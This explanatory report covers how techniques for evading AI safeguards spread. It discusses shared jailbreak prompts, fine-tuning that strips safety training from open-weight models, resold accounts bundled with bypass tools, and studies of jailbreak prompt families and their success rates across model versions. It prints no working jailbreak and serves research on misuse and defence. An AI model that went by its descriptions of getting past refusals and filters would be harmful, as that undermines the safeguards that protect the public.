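# How techniques for evading AI safeguards spread through underground communities

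## What is being spread, and who spreads it?

Companies that make AI systems forbid certain uses, such as writing malicious software, planning an attack or producing sexual images of children. A safeguard is anything that stops a system from giving this forbidden help, whether it is part of the model's training, the software around the model or the rules about who may hold an account. An evasion technique is any method that gets around a safeguard and that one person can pass to another. Hobbyists, professional testers and offenders all look for such techniques, and many share their findings on forums, in chat groups and in illicit markets. Sharing a technique as text increases the harm it can do, because thousands of strangers can then use it.

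### Safeguards on hosted and downloaded models

Most people use a hosted (or "closed") model, which runs on the provider's computers and is available through a website, an app or a programming interface. Because every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider can apply several safeguards in sequence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this defence-in-depth, in which each layer has weaknesses but a later layer may stop a request that gets past an earlier one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen conversations, and later detection of misuse followed by action against it.

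The first safeguard is safety training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and it can be weak. On OpenAI's own set of hacking requests disguised to get past refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, declined 59 per cent, and Astra declined 91.5 per cent.

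Filters form the next layer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks answers above a set level of risk. On the two larger models in the family, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the full system caught 94.8 per cent of the biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity cases.

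Account enforcement works more slowly and relies on patterns that no single message would reveal. The provider may limit what an account can do, ask its holder to apply for vetted access, or ban it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The total includes bans for any breach of Anthropic's terms, including use from unsupported countries, so it is not a count of people who tried to get around the safeguards of Claude, the company's model.

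An open-weight model is fundamentally different because anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them. The developer may publish filters alongside the model, but users can leave them off, and the developer has no account to ban. The only safeguard built into the parameters is the safety training, which can still be good. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot in which the group Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and ranks Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, among the safest, next to Claude.

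But the user can also remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make the process tedious. Two models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot had already been fine-tuned to remove their safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests.

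### Prompts, altered models and access

The simplest thing to share is a prompt. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Universality makes a jailbreak worth sharing because recipients can use it for requests its author never thought of.

Finding a jailbreak can take considerable effort. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that his team had broken every system it examined, though the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the cost of reliable jailbreaking differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For the two strongest, the testers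 found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Someone who receives the finished text avoids this work and expense, and needs only an account and the ability to paste.

A provider cannot recall a text that people have already copied, but it can issue a patch, a change such as an updated filter or a retrained model that stops a known technique from working. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks found one that succeeded in 10 per cent of test tasks, and after further work on the safeguards its success rate fell to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and OpenAI reports that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

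Recipients need more to use altered open-weight models, and how much more depends on what is shared. To use a finished model, they need a computer powerful enough to run it, owned or rented, and someone able to install it, but they don't need to understand how it was altered. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small file of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour. It is much easier to send than a finished model, but the recipient must also have the original model. Using a fine-tuning recipe requires suitable hardware, training examples and some skill, but the recipient can repeat the work on the next model that comes out.

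Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update of OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that people download that model more than three million times a month, and that thousands of text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that copies with their safeguards removed circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

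The altered models are limited because removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and because the largest open-weight models are far too big to run on a home computer. Their size offers less protection than it seems to, since one person with enough hardware can run an altered model for paying customers.

The third commodity is access to hosted models through stolen, resold or shared accounts. The buyer needs money and a login but no technical knowledge. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a forum seller who offered accounts with a $250-a-month subscription for $80 each. The provider can withdraw this access completely by closing the account as soon as it notices, though the seller may have others in stock.

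A stolen account mainly helps its user evade account enforcement, because any ban falls on the rightful owner. The model's refusals and the filters still apply, which gives sellers a reason to bundle access with a technique for getting past them. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes a group that used exposed credentials to reach Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models, built tools to get past the safeguards, and sold the access and tools with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Accounts with vetted access would presumably sell for more, since they face looser limits on sensitive work. OpenAI requires individual members of its vetted cybersecurity programme to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable models.

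### Who shares them

Many of the people who share evasion techniques are not criminals. Some are hobbyists who treat a refusal as a puzzle or resent being refused. Others are red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do, sometimes under contract to the provider. Breaking a provider's rules is often legal, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, so it is hard to tell from a post alone what its author intends.

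According to the same article, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence organisation Open Measures, found that jailbreaking has grown from a niche interest into an activity divided between platforms. People discover techniques on an anonymous public message board, improve them in chat groups, and sell them in messaging channels. The same technique may therefore reach a bored student and a fraudster within a week, without either knowing of the other.

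Underground forums, where people discuss or sell illicit methods, tools and services, range from open sites full of beginners to closed ones that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. In November 2025 the security company that supplied Dupont and colleagues with data was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 markets, and it also had more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Police and security analysts use false identities on these sites and have to contribute regularly to remain credible, so an unknown share of the conversation comes from them.

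Groups that produce sexual abuse imagery use different tools, most commonly modified open-weight image models, according to Bengio and colleagues, so hosted services' patches and bans hardly affect them. Researchers studying cybercrime can also easily miss these groups. Dupont and colleagues excluded threads about AI-made pornography and non-consensual intimate images, which came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to their question. That choice is defensible in a study of hackers, but it means one of the best-documented harms barely appears in the forum evidence.

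These categories describe places and purposes better than people, because people belong to several at once. Neves found members of prominent cybercrime groups who also belonged to violent extremist ones, and sellers who used extremist channels to advertise tools for harassment, extortion and producing abuse imagery. "Sovereign citizens", a less dangerous group who deny that the state's laws bind them, also trade prompts for coaxing the answers they want from chatbots and split the cost of subscriptions.

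### How a new practice spreads

The sociologist Everett Rogers, author of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), defined diffusion as the process by which an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The theory grew out of research on farming, including a study of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid maize over more than a decade. It applies fairly well to forums, where a member, like a farmer, hears of something new, asks more experienced people whether it works, tries it, and then keeps it or gives it up.

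Plotted against time, the number of people who have adopted an innovation tends to form an S. The line rises slowly while a few people experiment, then steeply as others copy them, and it levels off when few are left to persuade. Rogers divided adopters by how early they join:

| Adopters | Share | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | try new things despite the uncertainty |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | choose carefully; others respect their opinion |
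| Early majority | 34% | follow the opinion leaders |
| Late majority | 34% | wait for more evidence or social pressure |
| Laggards | 16% | distrust changes to their routine |

Rogers derived the percentages by assuming that adoption times follow a bell curve. He drew his boundaries at the average, at one and two standard deviations before it, and at one after it. Dupont and colleagues treat the shares as indicative only, and even that may be too generous for evasion techniques, since nobody knows how many potential users there are. The roles are easier to recognise, as when one person spends seven hours finding a jailbreak, a respected member tests it and vouches for it, and the rest paste it. Maize seed kept growing as its use spread, but a patch can make a prompt worthless when it is only halfway up its adoption curve.

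Rogers named five attributes that speed adoption, and a copied prompt does well on all of them:

- Advantage: it gets an answer out of a strong hosted model that would otherwise refuse.
- Compatibility: it goes into the chat window that the recipient already uses.
- Simplicity: it needs no programming, and Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), who analysed more than two million real conversations, found jailbreak attempts no more complex than ordinary chats.
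- Trialability: a test takes a minute and costs nothing, apart from the risk of a ban.
- Observability: a screenshot of the answer shows everyone else that it worked.

An altered model also has a clear advantage because it does not refuse requests, but it is harder to set up and try out. A resold account is simple to use, but the buyer usually has to pay a stranger before finding out whether it works.

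A provider that patches a jailbreak while only a handful of people are experimenting with it avoids the period of rapid spread, but a patch achieves little after most users have moved on. Whoever finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A provider can see its own traffic, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes using the operations the company disrupted to strengthen its safeguards. But a provider cannot see how people use a model running on someone else's computer, and it learns what people say in a vetted forum only if someone inside passes it on.

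## How do illicit forums pass on knowledge?

Criminologists began studying how people on hacking and fraud forums learn from one another long before those people could ask chatbots. Much of the evidence concerns carding, the fraudulent use of stolen payment-card data, and most of the rest comes from general hacking forums with many beginners. Anyone on these sites could copy instructions in seconds, but learning to profit from them often took months, and the most knowledgeable members had good reasons not to share what they knew.

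### Learning from other offenders

Explanations usually start with social learning theory. In the 1940s, the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland argued that people learn crime from those they associate with, much as they learn anything else. He called this differential association. They learn both techniques and "definitions", his word for attitudes that make an offence seem acceptable. Ronald Akers later developed the idea, arguing that people imitate others and continue if they expect more reward than punishment.

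Research on online offending fits this picture fairly well. *Characterizing Eve* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier interviews and surveys with people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee. Most of them were young men who had heard of booters in gaming and hacker communities, used them as customers, and then set up their own. Dupont and colleagues cite a study of illegal music downloading among university students, in which conversations with other people had influenced 80 per cent of those who took it up.

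But Dupont and colleagues also object that the theory explains who becomes an offender better than it explains how new ways of offending arise. Researchers have mostly used it to explain why some people conform and others don't, which is adequate for street crime or drug use, where methods change slowly. In cybercrime, attackers and defenders constantly respond to each other, and a theory about the influence of bad company cannot predict which method will come next or who will try it first. They turn to Rogers's account of diffusion for that.

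The objection matters less if forum members rarely invent anything. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, argue that new kinds of attack seldom come from the underground, which lacks the money, equipment and research skills to develop them. Academics, security companies and government agencies do most of that work. Forum members are much better at adapting mature technology and finding ways to make money from it. If so, much of what forum members do is import, simplify and teach techniques, and social learning theory describes the teaching well.

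### Tutorials, questions and mentors

Tutorials are the most visible form of teaching. In *Discovering credit card fraud methods in online tutorials*, Van Hardeveld and colleagues (2016) studied guides to cashing out stolen card details and describe such guides as common, up to date and complete enough to act on. Because a tutorial sets out an offence in order, the researchers could use these texts to reconstruct a crime script, a step-by-step account of the offence. Pastrana and colleagues call tutorial writers "teachers" and note that some also run a help desk.

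Newcomers look for instructional material early, but their posting on the boards that offer it soon drops. Hughes and Hutchings, in *Digital Drift and the Evolution of a Large Cybercrime Forum*, followed people who joined a large hacking forum in 2010. In their first month, 21 per cent posted on the beginners' board and 15 per cent on the tutorials board. A month later, the shares were 7 and 5 per cent. Some had presumably learned enough or lost interest, and others may have kept reading without posting.

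Readers who get stuck have to ask for help, and how well that works depends on the forum. Flare, the threat-intelligence company that supplied Dupont and colleagues with data, compared the learning sections of one public and one private forum in *Private forums increase transmission of knowledge by malicious actors* (2021). It reported that 8 per cent of threads on the public forum reached a solution, against 37 per cent on the private one. Solutions took an average of 196 days on the public forum and 60 on the private one. Solved public threads contained only 2.2 messages on average, so many were probably questions that went unanswered until someone came across them.

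Two forums are a small sample, and Flare sells access to material from private ones. The private forum may have done better simply because it admitted more capable people. Still, the difference is large and suggests that a method can be available on a public forum for months while beginners fail to get it working.

Longer apprenticeships are harder to measure. Hughes and colleagues describe communities in which "skids", beginners who use other people's tools with little understanding, gradually learn from a small skilled core. Pastrana and colleagues found some evidence of this in CrimeBB, a collection of forum posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps for researchers. They identified 113 "key actors" among 572,000 accounts on one forum, using sources such as reports of arrests, a security company's list and advertisements for attack tools. Of the 34 who had posted for at least four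 years, most asked more than half of their questions in the first two years. A few were still asking at about the same rate after five or six years.

Experienced members also know things they could not easily put in a tutorial, such as when a deal feels wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. Other knowledge can be written down. In 2008 a technical fault allowed Dutch police to copy a closed carding forum with 1,846 members, 153,936 posts and 60,437 private messages. Soudijn and Zegers (2012), in *Cybercrime and virtual offender convergence settings*, found that members had written checklists for some parts of the fraud, such as avoiding recognition at a cash machine. Newcomers could follow these at once.

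Managing "money mules", people who let stolen money pass through their bank accounts, was much harder to learn from a text. It meant recruiting strangers, instructing them and coordinating their withdrawals before the bank noticed. Specialists charged up to half of the money for this. One member warned beginners that perhaps one in a thousand, or one in five thousand, ever recovered their costs. This was a complaint rather than a measurement, but the member had access to the forum's instructions.

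According to Hughes and colleagues, people who sold hard-to-use tools began charging for help setting them up, and later sold the tool and the help together as a service. Customers no longer had to learn anything, so a technique can gain thousands of users while the number of people who understand it hardly grows. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers value the friendships and identity that come with learning to hack as much as the knowledge itself, so an easier source of instruction would not necessarily draw them away from a forum.

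### Trust among strangers

A novice who finds ten guides to the same fraud cannot tell which ones work. Trying them out is risky, because some of the software on offer contains malware aimed at other forum members. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they pay less for everything, and sellers of good products have less reason to stay.

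The carding forum that the Dutch police copied had an elaborate system for establishing trust among members. Joining cost $50, and newcomers needed two members as guarantors before they could read everything. Members rated one another's goods and services, sellers paid the administrator for the right to trade, and moderators gave a "verified" status to people they had checked. Anyone who cheated another member was labelled a "Ripper". Soudijn and Zegers point out that the system was weaker than it looked, since everyone used a nickname and a member could remove a bad label by paying a fine and finding new guarantors.

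Many forums also offer escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the payment until the buyer has what was promised. FutureLearn's *Humanising the Cyber Criminal* explains that on carding forums, the third party would test a sample of the stolen cards before exchanging the data for the money, which helped turn carding into an industry. Trend Micro's *Your Word Is Your Bond* adds deposits and arbitration as safeguards against cheating. Escrow works less well for knowledge than for card numbers, because a buyer who reads a guide to check its quality already has the contents. Sellers of methods therefore depend more on reputation.

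These arrangements seem to distinguish successful forums from the rest. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company They Keep*, searched 23 forum markets for 836 aliases of indicted offenders to see which markets serious criminals had used. The successful markets were more likely to have impartial administrators and verified sellers. Where such mechanisms fail, markets tend to fill up with repackaged malware and years-old password databases. Indictments reveal only the offenders who were caught, and good rules may be a result of a market's success as well as a cause. Still, the finding suggests that the number of advertisements for a technique is an unreliable measure of its spread, because the most advertised techniques may no longer work.

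### When a method is worth more as a secret

*An analysis of underground forums* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of six forums and found that members mostly traded payment services, game accounts, credit cards and financial accounts. Goods like these run out. A stolen card, for example, is useful only until the bank blocks it. A method is different because the seller still has it after the sale. But each additional user competes for the same victims and makes defenders more likely to notice and close the gap, so a purely selfish offender with a good method would use it and say nothing.

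Many forum members teach others, partly for status. The Register (2011) reported on a study by the security company Imperva of a large forum where experienced hackers sought "street cred" by teaching beginners, then moved on once they had a reputation. Reputation is also worth money on a site where buyers use it to choose sellers. A free tutorial can advertise the writer's paid services, and the writer gives away little if the tutorial leaves out the most valuable step.

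Members also discuss their schemes to recruit partners. The frauds on the Dutch carding forum needed malware sellers, translators, mule managers and people to withdraw the cash, and someone who said nothing about a scheme would have struggled to find them. Other members sell what they know. Selling a guide makes most sense for an author who cannot exploit the method on a large scale or who expects it to stop working soon.

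Some methods are eventually given away for free. In September 2016, the source code of Mirai, a program for hijacking internet-connected devices, appeared on the forum that Pastrana and colleagues studied. Other people used it to build several new botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and attacked websites or mined cryptocurrency with them. An author loses little by giving away malware that defenders are already studying, and once many people are running copies, investigators have more trouble finding the original author. The recipients may still do a lot of damage, because a tool that no longer earns its author much can be much better than what a beginner had before.

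These incentives suggest that a typical method starts as private, then goes on sale, and becomes free once it has lost most of its value to the people who first had it. This sequence is only a plausible inference, because the forum studies count members and messages and do not track individual methods over time. If it is right, a technique's first public appearance is a poor guide to its age.

Fear of the police, however, makes members say less. The American forum Shadowcrew collapsed in 2004 after an arrested administrator became an informant. DarkMarket, an English-language carding forum, ended in 2008 with 60 arrests, and one of its administrators turned out to be an FBI agent. In a talk on online black markets, Décary-Hétu listed further dangers for members, including that a forum archives everything they write. In the Dutch case, for example, the officers who copied the site in 2008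 could read posts going back to 2003.

Members respond by moving sensitive conversations elsewhere. The carding forum's rules forbade closing a deal on the site, so buyers and sellers used outside messaging services. Sun, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2019), who studied private interactions on underground forums, observe that users tend to share as little as possible in public and follow up in private messages. Researchers usually see such messages only when somebody leaks a forum's database, and the leaked copy includes nothing sent after it was made.

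Administrators also hunt for infiltrators. On Darkode, a forum for experienced cybercriminals, they secretly marked each page so that a screenshot would reveal which account had taken it. They could then ban the researcher behind the account. When they realised that outsiders knew about the marking, according to Krebs on Security (2013), they came up with the idea of faking a previously unknown flaw in Java. An outsider who gets into a closed forum may therefore be reading something the administrators planted.

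### A small core and a changing crowd

Few people stay on a large open forum for long. Hughes and Hutchings found that roughly 94 per cent of members were active for less than twelve months (601,642, against about 38,800 who were active for longer). The share still posting a year after joining fell from 37 per cent for those who joined in 2009 to 13 per cent for those who joined in 2018. Some people hold several accounts, and the data cannot show who reads without posting, although silent readers may well be the largest audience for a ready-made technique.

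Both CrimeBB studies concern the same forum, so generalising from them is risky. *Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums* (Caines, Pastrana and colleagues, 2018) shows how lopsided the material was at that time. The six forums it lists range from 430 to 557,406 members, and the largest accounts for about 82 per cent of the posts.

Some serious offenders on this forum post much less than others. Pastrana and colleagues grouped their key actors by activity. Five of them averaged about 18,000 posts each, while another 24 averaged only 413. Most key actors were closely connected to one another, partly because the researchers had found 22 of them by looking at the closest contacts of people already on the list. They also identified "bridges", members who were in touch with several key actors and linked otherwise separate groups.

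People who are active in more than one forum are harder to study, because researchers usually treat each account as a separate person. Such people must exist, since Neves found the same individuals in cybercrime and extremist groups. They can take a method from a closed forum to an open one in an afternoon if they have a reason to.

Researchers disagree about how much a forum depends on its central members. Earlier network analysis of the Dutch carding forum found no clear core, and Soudijn and Zegers concluded that arresting prominent individuals would achieve little because others could easily replace them. Flare found that a handful of members did most of the mentoring on the public forum it studied, and suggested that removing them could significantly reduce learning there. In *Computer-Supported Cooperative Crime*, Garg, Afroz and colleagues found that the three forums they studied were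 each divided into competing communities. The smaller communities had 100 to 230 members and two ranks. On the one forum with enough bans to analyse, banning members changed the structure about as much as ordinary departures did.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A network can keep its structure after losing a good teacher, even if nobody left can answer the difficult questions. The tutorials stay online regardless. Removing people should therefore slow the spread of skills that need practice much more than the spread of anything a reader can copy.

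This structure has mixed effects on how fast knowledge spreads. News can travel quickly within a small group whose members trust each other, but it may go no further until one of them gains something by releasing it. A single post can then reach a huge audience, but most of those readers will leave within a year, and the people who replace them will ask the same questions again. Even in a closed forum, members could be slow to agree. In 2003, members of the Dutch carding forum were arguing about whether an online payment system was useful to them. By 2008 everyone accepted it, after some had worked out how to turn the balance into cash. Agreement may have come well before 2008, but it clearly took more than someone posting the idea.

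Over longer periods, the subjects of discussion change very little. Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues (2026), in *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web*, tracked 25,065 dark-web sites from 2020 to 2026 and found about 75 per cent of the discussion in a small set of persistent topics and about 3 per cent in short-lived ones. The median topic lasted 75 months, roughly the length of the study, so its true lifespan could be much longer. But these topics are broad categories, such as botnets or forged documents, so a method within one can appear, spread and stop working without affecting the totals.

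## How do shared prompts travel, change and die out?

A shared prompt is easier to trace than most illicit methods because people tend to copy it almost word for word. Researchers can collect the copies, sort them by date, and see where the prompt first appeared and how people changed it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for the first year after ChatGPT's release. The models it tested are long obsolete, but its results show in unusual detail how a prompt spreads.

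### Families of similar text

The team collected prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They found 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. They identified the jailbreaks mainly by tags that users had added, then asked three people to label a random sample of 400 prompts. The three people's labels agreed almost perfectly with one another.

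Shen and colleagues looked for jailbreaks that were versions of each other by comparing every pair by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. Only about 4,500 of the nearly one million possible pairs (0.457 per cent) met this threshold. They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into groups, with far more links inside the groups than chance would produce.

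This gave 131 groups, which they call "jailbreak communities". In network analysis, a community is a densely connected set of points, and here the points are texts. Each community is therefore a family of similar prompts. The count doesn't show how many groups of people shared them, since one person could post prompts from several families and dozens of strangers could post from the same one. This distinction is easily lost in summaries. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), for example, refers to 131 jailbreak communities "over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which most readers would take to mean 131 groups of people.

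The number also depends on the method. Levenshtein distance compares spelling, so a prompt rewritten from scratch around the same idea would probably fall outside the original family. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes an earlier project, WildTeaming, that searched real conversations with chatbots and found about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics. One prompt can combine several tactics, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Still, Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people chose to publish, and these are probably a small part of what users try.

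### Casual posters and persistent ones

As on the hacking forums, a few regulars contributed a disproportionate share of the work, while most others came and went. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and commenters on those posts often discussed whether the prompt worked at all. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These accounts were 3.5 per cent of the total and shared at most about 250 prompts, or 18 per cent of the collection. The most active account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to new models.

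About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts, which came on average from two accounts on two sources over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt's effectiveness may explain the difference, since people share prompts that work and make their own versions of them.

Their own tests support this only weakly. They put 390 forbidden questions to each model five times with each prompt, and counted a success when the model answered the question. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, prompts from the 11 largest families succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time. A random selection of 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time, and 16 of these succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Some very effective prompts never caught on, perhaps because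 nobody with a following vouched for them.

Jailbreaks also grew longer over the year. They averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and the longest appeared in June, September and November, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. The longer prompts did not work significantly better, although their growth and timing suggest an arms race. Creo and colleagues also reject the idea that jailbreaks keep getting more elaborate, because complexity stayed within a limit over time in the conversations they analysed, even in specialised communities.

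More recent changes may be hard to see in the text of a single prompt. The security company Bitsight studied forums, code repositories, Telegram channels and private messages from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes the earlier trade in copied prompts as noisy, unverified and often useless, and reports that some users have since moved past fixed texts. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* reports that jailbreaks are turning into reusable procedures that involve several models and repeated attempts. Bitsight sells protection against such threats, and some users' experiments do not show that most have changed their habits. But if the trend is real, comparing prompt texts will reveal less and less about what people pass on.

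### From chat groups to collection sites

In 2023, most families of shared prompts started on Reddit or Discord. The oldest large family, which gave the paper *Do Anything Now* its title, appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January, and variants began appearing on other forums and servers on 9 February. Prompts reached the collection websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

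Some users deliberately slowed the spread of prompts. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which users asked others not to repost the prompts in public, where the provider might notice them. A fraudster with a good method has the same reason to keep it secret, but these users were apparently sharing the prompts with each other for free.

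The websites soon became the main source of jailbreaks. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62 per cent of each month's jailbreaks, but from September the websites supplied more than 75 per cent. Two of the newest large families appeared only on a single website. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to publish prompts and models together on the websites as a ready-made package, and used the forums to advertise them. Part of the shift may come from the sample, because three of the six Discord servers yielded no prompts after September and the team did not replace them.

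Collection sites made it easier for strangers to choose among jailbreaks. Fortune (2023) described one where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote on how well they worked. Its founder also wrote a newsletter that, by his account, gained several thousand followers in about two months. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one such site that briefly vetted each submission and ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. This gave beginners some of the protection that ratings provide on a carding forum, without a fee or a guarantor.

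But the ranking reflected a prompt's whole history. Users could change their votes when a prompt stopped working, though those who had moved on had little reason to return and do so. The site that *JailbreaksOverTime* describes ran until 2024, yet Shen and colleagues found no new prompts there after May 2023. A visitor in its last months would have seen old favourites, with no easy way to tell which still worked.

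### Still online and still working

The same problem affects the best-known figure for how long a prompt lasts. Shen and colleagues identified five prompts that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The 240 days is how long the text had stayed on the internet, while the success rates come from versions of the models released in March 2023. Together, the figures don't show that OpenAI left a nearly perfect jailbreak unpatched for eight months.

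The team tested how well the prompts worked over time by running them on three successive versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

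The first column is high because the forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered anyway. By November, adding a jailbreak usually hurt the user's chances of getting an answer, since the model was four times as likely to answer the question without one. The model even refused simple arithmetic when it followed one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves, regardless of the question that followed.

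The prompts therefore worked about equally well for months, then suddenly failed at some point between June and November. But when the researchers reworded them, the best success rate on the November version rose from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. Three prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time without any changes, and two of those came from Discord. They may have lasted because they were little known, since a provider is more likely to come across a text that thousands of people are pasting.

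A third measure of a prompt's life is how long people keep posting new versions of it. They posted versions of the oldest large family for 276 days, from January to 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues think patches may have ended the posting, but users may also have grown bored or found something better. This measure comes closest to diffusion in Rogers's sense, although it misses everyone who used a prompt without posting it.

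Hughes and colleagues report that members of cybercrime forums have more recently described techniques that last a week or less. Both this figure and the 240 days can be true, because a prompt that worked for a week can stay on a website for years. Providers may also have become much faster at patching. But the forum figure relies on users' accounts, and users cannot always tell why an attempt failed, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Sellers may also prefer not to admit that their product has stopped working. Neither number is a reliable average for how long jailbreaks work.

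A prompt can fail on one model and work on another, so it may have no single success rate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests of 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7 per cent of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7 per cent worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. Results for the remaining 89 per cent or so depended on the model or were uncertain even on a single one. Prompts that were reliable on one model carried over more often to others built on the same base model. A prompt may therefore still work on a related model elsewhere after a provider patches its own service.

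Old prompts also tend to lose effectiveness gradually. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested well-known jailbreaks on a range of commercial AI products. The approach used by the oldest large family from 2023 was less successful than it had once been, but many other simple, single-message methods still worked. People keep producing new variants, so a filter trained on older prompts gradually misses more of the new ones.

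### Do online communities get there first?

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues argue in *PrompTrend* (2025) that online communities often discover weaknesses weeks or months before formal security assessments do. They built an automated system that monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and specialised security forums from January to May 2025. It collected 352 possible jailbreaks and related techniques. Of these, 312 were usable, and 198 remained after the team removed items with nearly the same meaning.

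The system found 43 per cent of these items on Discord, 31 per cent on Reddit, 18 per cent on GitHub and 8 per cent on the security forums, which leaves none for X. The items may have started elsewhere. The system also did not monitor the collection websites that had taken over in late 2023, so the figures cannot show whether people had returned to chat groups or had never left them.

The team then tested the items on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Success rates ranged from 0.6 per cent on GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the overall rate was 2 per cent. That rate is an average over 71 altered versions of each item, including translations and encoded text, so it doesn't show that almost nothing people shared in 2025 worked. If every item had worked in exactly one of its versions, the rate would have been 1.4 per cent. Another 45 per cent of the answers were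 neither clear refusals nor full compliance.

Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 tests, more than 198 items would require. They attribute the excess to repeated attempts after technical failures, but 312 items in 71 versions on nine models come to exactly 199,368, so the team may have tested the duplicates too. If so, widely copied items counted several times in the results.

Gasmi and colleagues cite a source for the claim that communities are weeks or months ahead, rather than drawing it from these data. Their diagram of a jailbreak spreading across platforms uses a hypothetical example. They designed the system to retest items after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would measure lifetimes directly, but their published results come from a single round. To show that a community was first, they would also need the date when a professional tester found the same weakness, which companies rarely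 publish.

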